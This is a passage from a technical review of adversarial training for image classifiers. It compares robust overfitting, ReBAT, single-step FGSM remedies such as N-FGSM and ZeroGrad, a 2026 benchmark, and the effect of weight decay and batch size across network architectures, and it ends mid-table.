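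The choice of checkpoint also changes how the architectures compare. At the best checkpoint, MobileNetV2 is 1.50 points less robust than PreAct ResNet-18 and 5.93 points less robust than WRN-34-10. At the last checkpoint, it is 2.96 points more robust than PreAct ResNet-18 and only 0.60 points less robust than WRN-34-10, which has roughly twenty times as many parameters. MobileNetV2 compares better at the last checkpoint because the other networks have deteriorated more, so comparing only last checkpoints could make it look like an unusually robust design.

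### How ReBAT works

The same paper offers an explanation for the fall and a remedy called rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT). The explanation starts from non-robust features, patterns that help to identify a class in ordinary images but that an attacker can change within the budget. Suppose an attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training picture of a dog. While the learning rate is high, the network classifies the picture as a cat and can't learn otherwise. After the rate is cut, the smaller updates let the network memorise that this picture shows a dog, and so learn to associate the cat-like patterns with the label "dog". At test time, an attacker can take a picture of a cat, add more of the same cat-like patterns, and get the answer "dog". This attack is easier than the one needed before the cut, when the attacker had to add patterns from another class.

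Several experiments on PreAct ResNet-18 support this account. The fall did not occur when the researchers kept the learning rate at 0.1, and it followed the cut at each of the times they tried. They also collected altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these correctly without a cut, but most of them after one. As the account predicts, where the network had often mistaken one class for another in training, the reverse mistake became more common on test images after the cut.

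Cutting the learning rate may matter less than the low rate that follows. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, and robust test accuracy began to fall before any cut.

ReBAT makes it harder for the network to memorise such details. Alongside the weights θ, the training program keeps a second set φ, which is a moving average of past values of θ. It then adds a penalty to the PGD-AT loss:

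$$\varphi \leftarrow \gamma\varphi + (1-\gamma)\theta, \qquad L_{\text{ReBAT}} = L(f_\theta(x'), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, f_\varphi(x')\big)$$

With γ at 0.999, the averaged network changes slowly. The penalty encourages the current network to keep its predictions on the attacked image x′ close to those of the averaged network. This resembles CAT, except that the partner is an average of the network's own past versions. ReBAT also cuts the learning rate much less sharply than usual. For CIFAR-10, the researchers divided it by 1.5 on PreAct ResNet-18 and by 1.3 on WRN-34-10, instead of the usual 10.

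In their tests on PreAct ResNet-18, most of the gain at the best checkpoint came from averaging the weights, while the gentler cut prevented most of the drop between the best and last checkpoints. Averaging with the usual sharp cut raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint from 47.51% to 49.89%, but the last checkpoint still had only 43.83%. The gentler cut then raised the last checkpoint to 50.58% and the best to 50.81%, and the penalty added another 0.64 and 0.32 points.

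### ReBAT's gains on four architectures

The next table gives ReBAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, and its gains over PGD-AT at the same checkpoint, in percentage points.

| Architecture | ReBAT, best | ReBAT, last | Gain, best | Gain, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 51.13 | 51.22 | 3.62 | 8.91 |
| WRN-34-10 | 54.78 | 54.80 | 2.84 | 8.93 |
| VGG-16 | 47.24 | 47.13 | 3.05 | 7.47 |
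| MobileNetV2 | 47.66 | 47.35 | 1.65 | 2.08 |

ReBAT improves robust accuracy on all four architectures, so the direction of the gain holds. The size depends heavily on the checkpoint, for a reason that is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{last}} = \text{gain}_{\text{best}} + \text{fall}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{fall}_{\text{method}}$$

ReBAT's gain over PGD-AT at the last checkpoint equals its gain at the best checkpoint, plus PGD-AT's fall from best to last, minus ReBAT's fall. On VGG-16, this is 3.05 + 4.53 − 0.11 = 7.47. More than half of that gain comes from PGD-AT's fall, which early stopping would have avoided. On MobileNetV2, PGD-AT falls much less, and the sum is 1.65 + 0.74 − 0.31 = 2.08. ReBAT's gain on VGG-16 is therefore 3.6 times its gain on MobileNetV2 at the last checkpoint, but only 1.8 times at the best checkpoint.

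The gains at the best checkpoint are the fairer measure for anyone who can set aside images for early stopping. ReBAT beats early-stopped PGD-AT by at least 1.65 points on every architecture in the table, whereas in 2020 the usual remedies for overfitting barely improved on early stopping. ReBAT's effect on clean accuracy also varies by architecture. At the last checkpoint, its clean accuracy was 3.27 points below PGD-AT's on VGG-16 (78.37% against 81.64%) but almost equal on MobileNetV2.

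The late fall in robust accuracy can explain at most indirectly why ReBAT gains less on MobileNetV2 even at the best checkpoint, since PGD-AT's accuracy has not yet fallen at that point. On PreAct ResNet-18, PGD-AT peaked at about epoch 110 and ReBAT at about epoch 170, so preventing overfitting gave the network more time to improve. If overfitting does not cut PGD-AT's progress short on MobileNetV2, ReBAT has less room to improve on it.

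The settings could also be responsible. The researchers used different penalty weights and learning-rate cuts for PreAct ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, but they list none for VGG-16 or MobileNetV2. They may have reused existing settings for these two networks or retuned them. On PreAct ResNet-18, too strong a penalty lowered both clean and robust accuracy. If the penalty was also too strong for MobileNetV2, a weaker one might give a larger gain than the table shows.

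### Training labels that do not fit the attacked images

Two studies from 2021 trace robust overfitting to the labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that adversarial training gives an attacked image the label of the clean original, even if the attack has made the image more ambiguous. Suppose that, after an attack, a picture of a cat should count as a cat with a probability of only 90%. If the training set calls every such picture a cat, the effect is like having wrong labels on about 10% of them. For an idealised classifier that knows the true probabilities, and under assumptions about how smoothly they vary, the researchers derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p_e. Without its smaller correction terms, it is:

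$$p_e \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}$$

Here q is the average probability that an image's given label is right, σ_m describes how the true probabilities curve as the pixels change, and L describes how fast they change. The bound rises with the perturbation budget and with the ambiguity of the images. It does not depend on the network's architecture, so in this idealised case the noise is the same for every architecture, though whether it does harm depends on whether the network memorises it.

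In support of this account, Dong, Liu and Shang found that ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images also led to overfitting, while ordinary training on images with random noise did not, even when the noise was strong.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a similar explanation in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They argue that a label giving 100% probability to one class is wrong for training images close to a boundary between classes. To see whether the same images are hard for different networks, they trained two networks of one architecture from different random starts and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.85 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), so the networks agreed on which of two images was harder about 92% of the time. They report a similar result for two different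 architectures.

If the hard images are mostly the same for every architecture, a remedy that corrects their labels could plausibly work beyond ResNets. However, the correlation does not show that these images cause the fall in robust accuracy, or how quickly each architecture memorises them.

Both groups tried to stop the network from fitting these labels too closely. Dong, Liu and Shang used self-distillation. They mixed an adversarially trained network's predictions with the original labels and used the result as targets for a new network of the same architecture. The method chooses the mixing ratio and how much to soften the predictions by testing on held-out images, so it can adapt to a new architecture without manual tuning. On PreAct ResNet-18, it cut the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack between the best and last checkpoints from 5.93 points to 0.25. Accuracy was 1.70 points higher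 than with PGD-AT at the best checkpoint and 7.38 points higher at the last. The researchers also tested VGG and WideResNet networks and describe the improvements as consistent.

Dong, Xu and colleagues left the labels unchanged and added temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. On ResNet-18, this reduced the fall in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 5.90 points to 0.97. Robust accuracy rose by 2.85 points at the best checkpoint and 7.78 at the last. They report that the method also worked on VGG-16 and WRN-34-10.

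A later rerun by another group suggests that the benefit of temporal ensembling is less uniform than that. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* applied the method with its original settings to two residual networks. On PreAct ResNet-18, it gained 2.61 points over PGD-AT at the best checkpoint, and robust accuracy then fell by only 1.03 points. On WRN-34-10, the gain was 0.94 points and the fall was 2.32. The larger network had more overfitting to correct, but temporal ensembling corrected less of it, so more severe overfitting does not guarantee a larger gain from a given remedy at its original settings.

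### Why MobileNetV2 might overfit less

Low capacity could explain why a network avoids robust overfitting, because a network that cannot memorise the hard examples cannot overfit to them. MobileNetV2 has about a seventh as many parameters as VGG-16. Dong, Liu and Shang trained WideResNets of different widths with a constant learning rate. The smallest network's robust error on the test set fell throughout training, while a medium-sized network's error fell and then rose. In the largest network, WRN-28-5, the error rose and then fell again after 1,000 epochs.

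Other evidence makes capacity less convincing as the whole explanation. Rice and colleagues also varied the width of a WideResNet, this time with the usual cut in the learning rate, and found a clear gap between the best checkpoint and the end of training at every width. The gap did not always grow with width, falling from 8.2 points at ten times the basic width to 7.0 at twenty times. MobileNetV2 also had a higher robust accuracy than VGG-16 at the best checkpoint, so it was not too small to learn the task. It might still be too small to memorise the exceptions, but both width experiments stayed within one residual design and may not apply to MobileNetV2, which uses a different kind of convolution.

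Training length could produce the same result if MobileNetV2 memorises more slowly. On PreAct ResNet-18, memorisation continues past the usual 200 epochs, with robust accuracy on the training images rising from a little over 80% at epoch 200 to 94.67% at epoch 1,000. Network size and training length also seem to interact. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for only 100 epochs, robust accuracy fell on a WideResNet but not on PreAct ResNet-18. With a longer schedule, it fell on both. Dong, Xu and colleagues saw something similar with random training labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. TRADES fitted them on several architectures, but it seemed to need more epochs on DenseNet-121, one of the smaller networks. MobileNetV2 might therefore show the usual fall in robust accuracy after 500 or 1,000 epochs.

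Weight decay is the third possibility. On PreAct ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues could remove the fall with strong enough weight decay, but only by making the network less robust. The usual amount of weight decay might have the same effect on MobileNetV2, although the network's fairly high robust accuracy at the best checkpoint is evidence against this, if not decisive.

Researchers have tested all three factors on residual networks, but the ReBAT experiments vary none of them on MobileNetV2. A useful first measurement would be MobileNetV2's robust accuracy on the training images at epoch 200. If that accuracy were far below VGG-16's, MobileNetV2 would not yet have memorised its training set, and the next step would be to train it for longer, widen it or reduce the weight decay. If the two accuracies were about the same, MobileNetV2 would have memorised as much as VGG-16 without the usual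 loss of robustness, which explanations based on memorisation would have to account for.

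## Single-step training: when robustness collapses on different networks

Training with a single-step attack can lose nearly all robust accuracy within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting takes away a few points over many epochs. This sudden loss, called catastrophic overfitting, happens on both VGG-16 and residual networks, but it starts at a larger perturbation budget on VGG-16. The same remedy can therefore appear to add 48 points of robust accuracy on one network and almost none on another.

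### Why single-step training is cheap and how it fails

An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each attack step adds another of each. Training with seven-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, and training with single-step FGSM takes about twice as much.

For years, researchers thought FGSM training was useless against stronger attacks. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a small change could make it work. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and varied FGSM's starting point and step size. A "random start" adds noise of up to 8/255 to each pixel value before the step, and the program then clips the total change to the budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent. From here up to the 2026 benchmark, robust accuracy means accuracy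 against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, unless AutoAttack is named.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

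The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69, all with the same techniques for speeding up training. FGSM with a random start recovered most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time, but robustness collapsed again when the step was too large. The collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy, which was at least as high in the two collapsed networks as in the others.

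The collapse has to do with the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM relies on a linear approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

FGSM makes the worst permitted change if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. But FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point where that step lands. The network can therefore reduce its training loss without becoming robust, by making the loss curve so sharply near each image that following the gradient from the starting point produces a harmless change. Accuracy against FGSM then jumps, while accuracy against PGD falls to near zero because PGD's later steps find the harmful changes that FGSM now misses.

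Measurements of the loss and its gradients fit this account. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) plotted the loss around a test image and found it strongly curved after a collapse. The gradients with respect to the pixels had also grown by several orders of magnitude. Training with two-step PGD avoided the problem at the usual budget, but at 14/255 the average robust accuracy dropped sharply on both residual networks tested, and results varied widely between runs.

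Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) designed GradAlign to reduce the curvature directly. It penalises any difference in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby random point. GradAlign works at larger budgets than the random start does, but it needs roughly three times the compute of FGSM training, which removes much of the reason for using a single step.

### How N-FGSM uses noise

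N-FGSM keeps the cost of plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues changed the random start in two ways. They drew the noise η from a wider range, and they stopped clipping the result:

$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-k, k]^d$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, the step α equals the budget ε, and the noise limit k is normally 2ε. Suppose the budget is 8, the noise has raised a pixel value by 7, and the gradient step adds another 8. Clipping would cut the total from 15 to 8, leaving only 1 from the gradient step, whereas without clipping the pixel keeps the full step. With k = 2ε, the training images can therefore end up as far as 3ε from the originals, although the test attacks must still stay within ε. De Jorge and colleagues describe the noise as data augmentation, a harmless variation of the training image,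 and the FGSM step as an attack on that variation.

The larger changes alone do not explain why the method works. On PreAct ResNet-18, FGSM training with a larger step and no noise still collapsed. Training with a step of 1.25ε collapsed with noise of up to 0.5ε but reached 49.68% robust accuracy with noise of up to ε. Noise without any FGSM step gave little protection against the larger attacks. The noise seems to keep the loss smooth enough for a single step to remain a useful attack, although de Jorge and colleagues support this with plots and experiments, not a proof.

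### VGG-16 collapses at a larger budget

De Jorge and colleagues point out that earlier work on catastrophic overfitting had used only the ResNet family, so they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and N-FGSM at seven perturbation budgets. The table compares VGG-16's robust accuracy (%) with that of PreAct ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. Training and test attacks use the same budget.

| Budget | VGG-16, FGSM | VGG-16, N-FGSM | PreAct ResNet-18, FGSM | PreAct ResNet-18, N-FGSM | WRN-28-10, FGSM | WRN-28-10, N-FGSM |
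|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 62.94 | 63.32 | 67.11 | 67.09 | 69.59 | 69.11 |
| 6/255 | 52.72 | 53.00 | 56.33 | 56.62 | 38.69 | 58.29 |
| 8/255 | 44.00 | 44.30 | 0.00 | 48.12 | 0.00 | 49.53 |
| 10/255 | 0.07 | 38.25 | 0.00 | 41.56 | 0.00 | 42.37 |
| 12/255 | 0.80 | 33.36 | 0.00 | 36.43 | 0.00 | 36.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.31 | 25.72 | 0.00 | 27.67 | 0.00 | 25.01 |

Plain FGSM collapses on all three networks once the perturbation budget is large enough, and N-FGSM prevents this on each of them. At 8/255, VGG-16 is still robust but PreAct ResNet-18 has collapsed. WRN-28-10 is unreliable even at 6/255, where its average robust accuracy of 38.69% has a standard deviation of 26.54 points, about what two robust runs and one collapsed run would produce.

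N-FGSM's gains over FGSM on VGG-16 and PreAct ResNet-18 are similar at 6/255 (0.28 and 0.29 points) and at 10/255 (38.18 and 41.56 points). At 8/255 they are 0.30 and 48.12 points, because FGSM has collapsed on PreAct ResNet-18 but not yet on VGG-16. Testing only at 8/255 could therefore give the false impression that N-FGSM hardly works outside the ResNet family.

On VGG-16, clean accuracy under FGSM training rose from 73.39% to 82.60% when the training perturbation budget increased from 8/255 to 10/255, although a larger budget normally lowers it. The network had in effect stopped training on difficult examples. Such an unexpected rise is a sign of collapse that someone could notice without running PGD, but good clean accuracy alone doesn't show that training has avoided collapse.

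The distance between the collapse points is less certain than the table suggests. The budgets go up in steps of 2/255, so VGG-16 could collapse just above 8/255 and PreAct ResNet-18 just below it. Several VGG-16 results also have a reported standard deviation of exactly zero on clean accuracy, which would be unlikely across separate training runs and suggests that some come from a single run. Given how much WRN-28-10 varied at 6/255, a few more runs of VGG-16 at 8/255 might include a collapse.

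Parameter count does not explain the order, since VGG-16 has more parameters than PreAct ResNet-18 in the usual CIFAR-10 versions yet tolerated a larger perturbation budget. VGG-16's lack of skip connections could be responsible, but it differs from the two residual networks in too many other ways to tell. The dataset matters at least as much as the architecture. On PreAct ResNet-18, average robust accuracy under FGSM training had already dropped to 10.93% at 6/255 on CIFAR-100 and to 13.61% at 4/255 on the SVHN house numbers.

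The experiment also doesn't show how much less robust VGG-16 is when trained with N-FGSM instead of PGD, because de Jorge and colleagues don't report a PGD-trained VGG-16. At 8/255, ten-step PGD training beat N-FGSM by 3.21 points on PreAct ResNet-18 and 3.05 on WRN-28-10.

### Wider residual networks need stronger remedies

Wong and colleagues' random start is the clearest case of a remedy that works on one network but fails on a larger one in the same family. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, it gave 46.08% robust accuracy on PreAct ResNet-18 and 0.00% on WRN-28-10. A second group found the same contrast with WRN-34-10, so the result is unlikely to be due to one group's code.

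N-FGSM's standard noise level carried over to WRN-28-10 better than GradAlign's penalty weight did. On CIFAR-10, the noise level worked at every budget up to 14/255, but at 16/255 de Jorge and colleagues had to double it to 4ε. The GradAlign weight used for PreAct ResNet-18 also worked on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it led to collapse at several budgets until they raised it. On SVHN, they could not find a competitive GradAlign setting for budgets of 6/255 or more, and some runs produced networks that gave almost every image the same label. They note that more tuning might have solved this.

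The threshold q in ZeroGrad is another setting that seems to depend on the network. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) blamed the collapse on pixels whose gradient is close to zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves these pixels as far as any other, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse their direction. They argue that these reversals change the attack abruptly and cause very large weight updates. On PreAct ResNet-18, the weights did change sharply in the same epoch as the collapse, but the timing alone can't show which caused the other.

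ZeroGrad leaves these pixels out of the attack. For each training image, it sorts the gradient values by size and sets the smallest share q to zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours for each of 1,024 pixels), so a q of 0.35 removes about 1,075 of them. Those values keep their random starting noise, and the rest move by twice the budget before clipping. Wong and colleagues had seen robustness collapse completely with a step of that size from a random start. With q at 0.35, ZeroGrad reached 47.55% on the same architecture.

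Training collapses if q is too low, but setting q higher than necessary weakens the attack. On PreAct ResNet-18, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.00% to 45.98%. The best value is therefore the lowest one that prevents collapse, which researchers have to find by trial. Golgooni and colleagues used 0.35 for their main CIFAR-10 results on PreAct ResNet-18 and 0.45 on a WideResNet-34.

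The architecture may not be the whole reason for the difference. The PreAct ResNet-18 results come from 30 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls, while the WideResNet results come from 52 epochs with a constant rate and one late cut. Golgooni and colleagues also used a q of 0.35 with the longer schedule in a separate measurement, apparently on PreAct ResNet-18, which suggests that the schedule did not require the higher value. But in a 100-epoch run they started at 0.25 and had to raise q to 0.45 during training, so training length can matter too. On PreAct ResNet-18, they used 0.45 for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for SVHN, a larger difference than the increase from 0.35 to 0.45 on the WideResNet. Measuring the effect of architecture alone would require training both networks on one schedule and raising q on each until the collapses stopped.

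### A compact vision transformer avoids the collapse

All the networks so far are convolutional. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) also trained a compact vision transformer, a small network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. They used FGSM without a random start or any other remedy. Robust accuracy rose smoothly at 8/255. At 16/255 it fluctuated more but did not collapse, whereas every convolutional network in the table above had lost its robustness by 10/255.

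To find which feature of the transformer was responsible, Li and colleagues tried two of them on PreAct ResNet-18. One was the transformer's use of patches that do not overlap, because it moves four pixels from one patch to the next. The first layer of PreAct ResNet-18 moves its 3 by 3 filters one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), so neighbouring filter positions overlap heavily. Increasing this stride to 2 or 3, and reducing a later one to keep the final maps the same size, made robust accuracy much more stable. A stride of 2 gave the best result, 47.2%.

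The other feature was the activation function. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, while transformers typically use smoother functions. Li and colleagues replaced ReLU with four smooth functions, and all four reduced or prevented the collapse. One of them, SoftPlus, has a parameter a that controls how sharp the bend is:

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{a}\log\big(1+e^{az}\big)$$

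A smaller *a* gives a gentler bend, and training became more stable as *a* decreased, which fits the idea that the collapse depends on a sharply curved loss. With *a* = 2, robust accuracy was 47.0%, but clean accuracy was only 74.9%, compared with 82.6% for ten-step PGD training. Combining the smooth activation with a stride of 2 avoided most of this drop in clean accuracy, giving 49.8% robust accuracy and 82.1% clean accuracy.

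Neither change fully explains the transformer's behaviour. At 16/255, robust accuracy collapsed to 0% for the network with a stride of 2. The network with the smooth activation kept 25.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 35.2%. The transformer also differs from PreAct ResNet-18 in how it combines information across the image, which this experiment did not vary. One small transformer on one dataset is too little evidence to conclude that transformers in general are immune.

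### The ranking of remedies changes on WRN-34-10

Li and colleagues tested five remedies besides changing the stride and the activation function. Random masking sets some pixels to zero before the FGSM step. Fixed masking does this to the same pixels of an image in every epoch. GradNorm penalises large gradients with respect to the pixels, and WeightNorm penalises how much of the attacker's change the first layer passes on. The fifth, GradAlign, served as a comparison. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint, in per cent.

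| Training method at 8/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, first-layer stride of 2 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| FGSM, random masking | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| FGSM, GradAlign | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| FGSM, smooth activation | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| FGSM, fixed masking | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM, WeightNorm | 42.8 | 44.8 |
| FGSM, GradNorm | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.2 | 52.2 |

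Random masking is nearly the best single remedy on PreAct ResNet-18 but one of the worst on WRN-34-10, while GradNorm rises from last of the seven remedies to second. The exact order on PreAct ResNet-18 may be partly due to chance, because many of the gaps are small and Li and colleagues repeated the evaluations but apparently not the training. The 12.6-point fall in random masking's score is far too large to be due to chance.

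Masking is a poor choice for WRN-34-10 because the network needs so much of it. Hiding 30% of the pixels was enough on PreAct ResNet-18, but Li and colleagues had to hide 70% to keep WRN-34-10 stable, which left the network training on images with most of their content missing. Masking still prevents complete collapse, so a test for collapse alone would count both networks as successes.

Single-step training can collapse on any of the convolutional networks in these studies, but at the usual budget the collapse can be prevented while still using a single-step attack. The budget at which training collapses and the strength of the remedy needed vary between networks. Within the residual family, the wider network was more fragile in nearly every comparison. None of the studies tested MobileNet, so it is unknown how fragile a network with depthwise convolutions would be. Anyone using a single-step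 method on a new architecture should test it with PGD at budgets above and below the one they care about, since a remedy that is only just strong enough may fail in the next run.

### The FastAT Benchmark

By 2026, researchers had tested the many single-step methods under such different conditions that it was hard to tell which were best. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty training methods in one codebase, mostly single-step, with PGD-AT for comparison. They trained every network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and allowed no additional or synthetic images. They chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and averaged each result over three runs. They also recorded training time and memory.

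The table shows selected results under AutoAttack, in per cent, with training times for CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. LIET reduces how much information about the correct label enters training, FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, and NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions on slightly altered versions of an image.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
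|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 44 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 | 25.00 | 18.15 | 32 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |

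LIET comes within half a point of averaged PGD-AT on both CIFAR datasets and slightly beats it on Tiny-ImageNet, in well under half the training time. Pan, Yao and other colleagues developed LIET themselves, but the code is public, so others can check the result. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. This is easiest to show against ordinary PGD-AT, which scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10. But that version seems to lack the weight averaging that the single-step methods had, so averaged PGD-AT is the fairer baseline, and no single-step method beat it on CIFAR-10.

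The choice of checkpoint probably explains most of the difference between plain FGSM's 37.28% in the benchmark and the 0.00% that Wong and colleagues reported. When Wong and colleagues stopped a plain FGSM run before it collapsed, it had 38.86% robust accuracy under PGD. The benchmark's selection rule also favours a checkpoint from before any collapse, so a method that fails halfway through training can still get a moderate score. The spread between runs is a better sign of such failures. FGSM from a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

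The benchmark holds architecture constant so that a stronger network cannot make a method look better. Pan and Yao used ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, two nearly identical designs from one family. The ranking is therefore untested on VGG, MobileNet or even a WideResNet. Pan and Yao found the order of the methods broadly similar across the three datasets, but NuAT fell from second place on CIFAR-10 to last on the other two. Given the drop in masking's score on WRN-34-10, a similar change in ranking on a new architecture would not be surprising.

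## Training settings whose effect depends on the architecture

The results of single-step and multi-step adversarial training also depend on ordinary settings such as weight decay, batch size and the treatment of batch normalisation. On one WideResNet, lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced robust accuracy under PGD-10 by more than seven points, several times the gain from a method such as CAT. Some settings have about the same effect on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, but others have a much larger effect on one of the two.

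### Twenty-one methods and one default recipe

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 published methods from the papers and their code. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 images, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Nine methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Even when two of these methods use the same architecture, different settings could explain a difference in their published scores.

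"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" measures how much each setting matters by changing one at a time from a default recipe. The recipe, which follows Rice and colleagues, is PGD-AT with ten attack steps, batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005, ReLU activations and unaltered labels. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 of 110. Each result comes from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 or both.

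### Weight decay can reverse a ranking

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Leaving out momentum, the update is:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\omega)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here η is the learning rate and ω is the weight decay. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two WideResNets after PGD-AT. The second network is twice as wide as the first.

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AA | WRN-34-20, clean | WRN-34-20, PGD-10 | WRN-34-20, AA |
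|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

Between the lowest and highest weight decay, robust accuracy rises by 7.15 and 7.83 points under PGD-10 and by 5.76 and 5.68 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changes by less than a point, so anyone who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy would miss the effect. With lower weight decay, WRN-34-10 learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Overfitting does not fully explain the difference in robustness, however. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, before the networks with low weight decay had overfitted, those networks were still less robust than the one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005.

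The choice of weight decay also helps explain a disagreement about whether TRADES beats PGD-AT. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10.

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 |

TRADES beats PGD-AT by 2.22 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 1.64 points when both use 0.0005. But PGD-AT with 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 1.25 points. In the slides for their paper, Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues made this uneven comparison when they found PGD-AT as good as TRADES. The inventors of TRADES, who used 0.0002 for both methods, found TRADES better, as did a third group that used 0.0005 for both. Early stopping was therefore not the only reason PGD-AT caught up with TRADES in 2020.

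The third group's results also show that WideResNets are not always this sensitive to weight decay. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-28-10 with six values of weight decay and tested the networks with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 50.72% with 0.0001 and 50.80% with 0.0005, a difference of 0.08 points, compared with the 5.76 points Pang and colleagues found. Removing weight decay altogether still lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points. Architecture is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 are so similar. Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate at different times, kept the better of two networks and used different software, and any of these could have contributed.

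*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found even greater sensitivity to weight decay in the network it introduces, DS-Net, which combines several kinds of block. DS-Net's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 54.14% with a weight decay of 0.0005, but 49.69% with either 0.0004 or 0.0007. Researchers therefore can't assume that a nearby weight decay will give similar robust accuracy, though the three experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the variation in sensitivity comes from the architecture.

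The effect of weight decay also depends on the training method. On WRN-34-10, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.47 points for PGD-AT and 2.89 for TRADES, but only 1.07 for single-step training from a random start. The single-step runs lasted only 15 epochs, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

### Batch size affects the wider network more

A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the updates per epoch from 391 to 98. A common remedy is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues tried four batch sizes with and without the rule. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent.

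| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31 | 52.48 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
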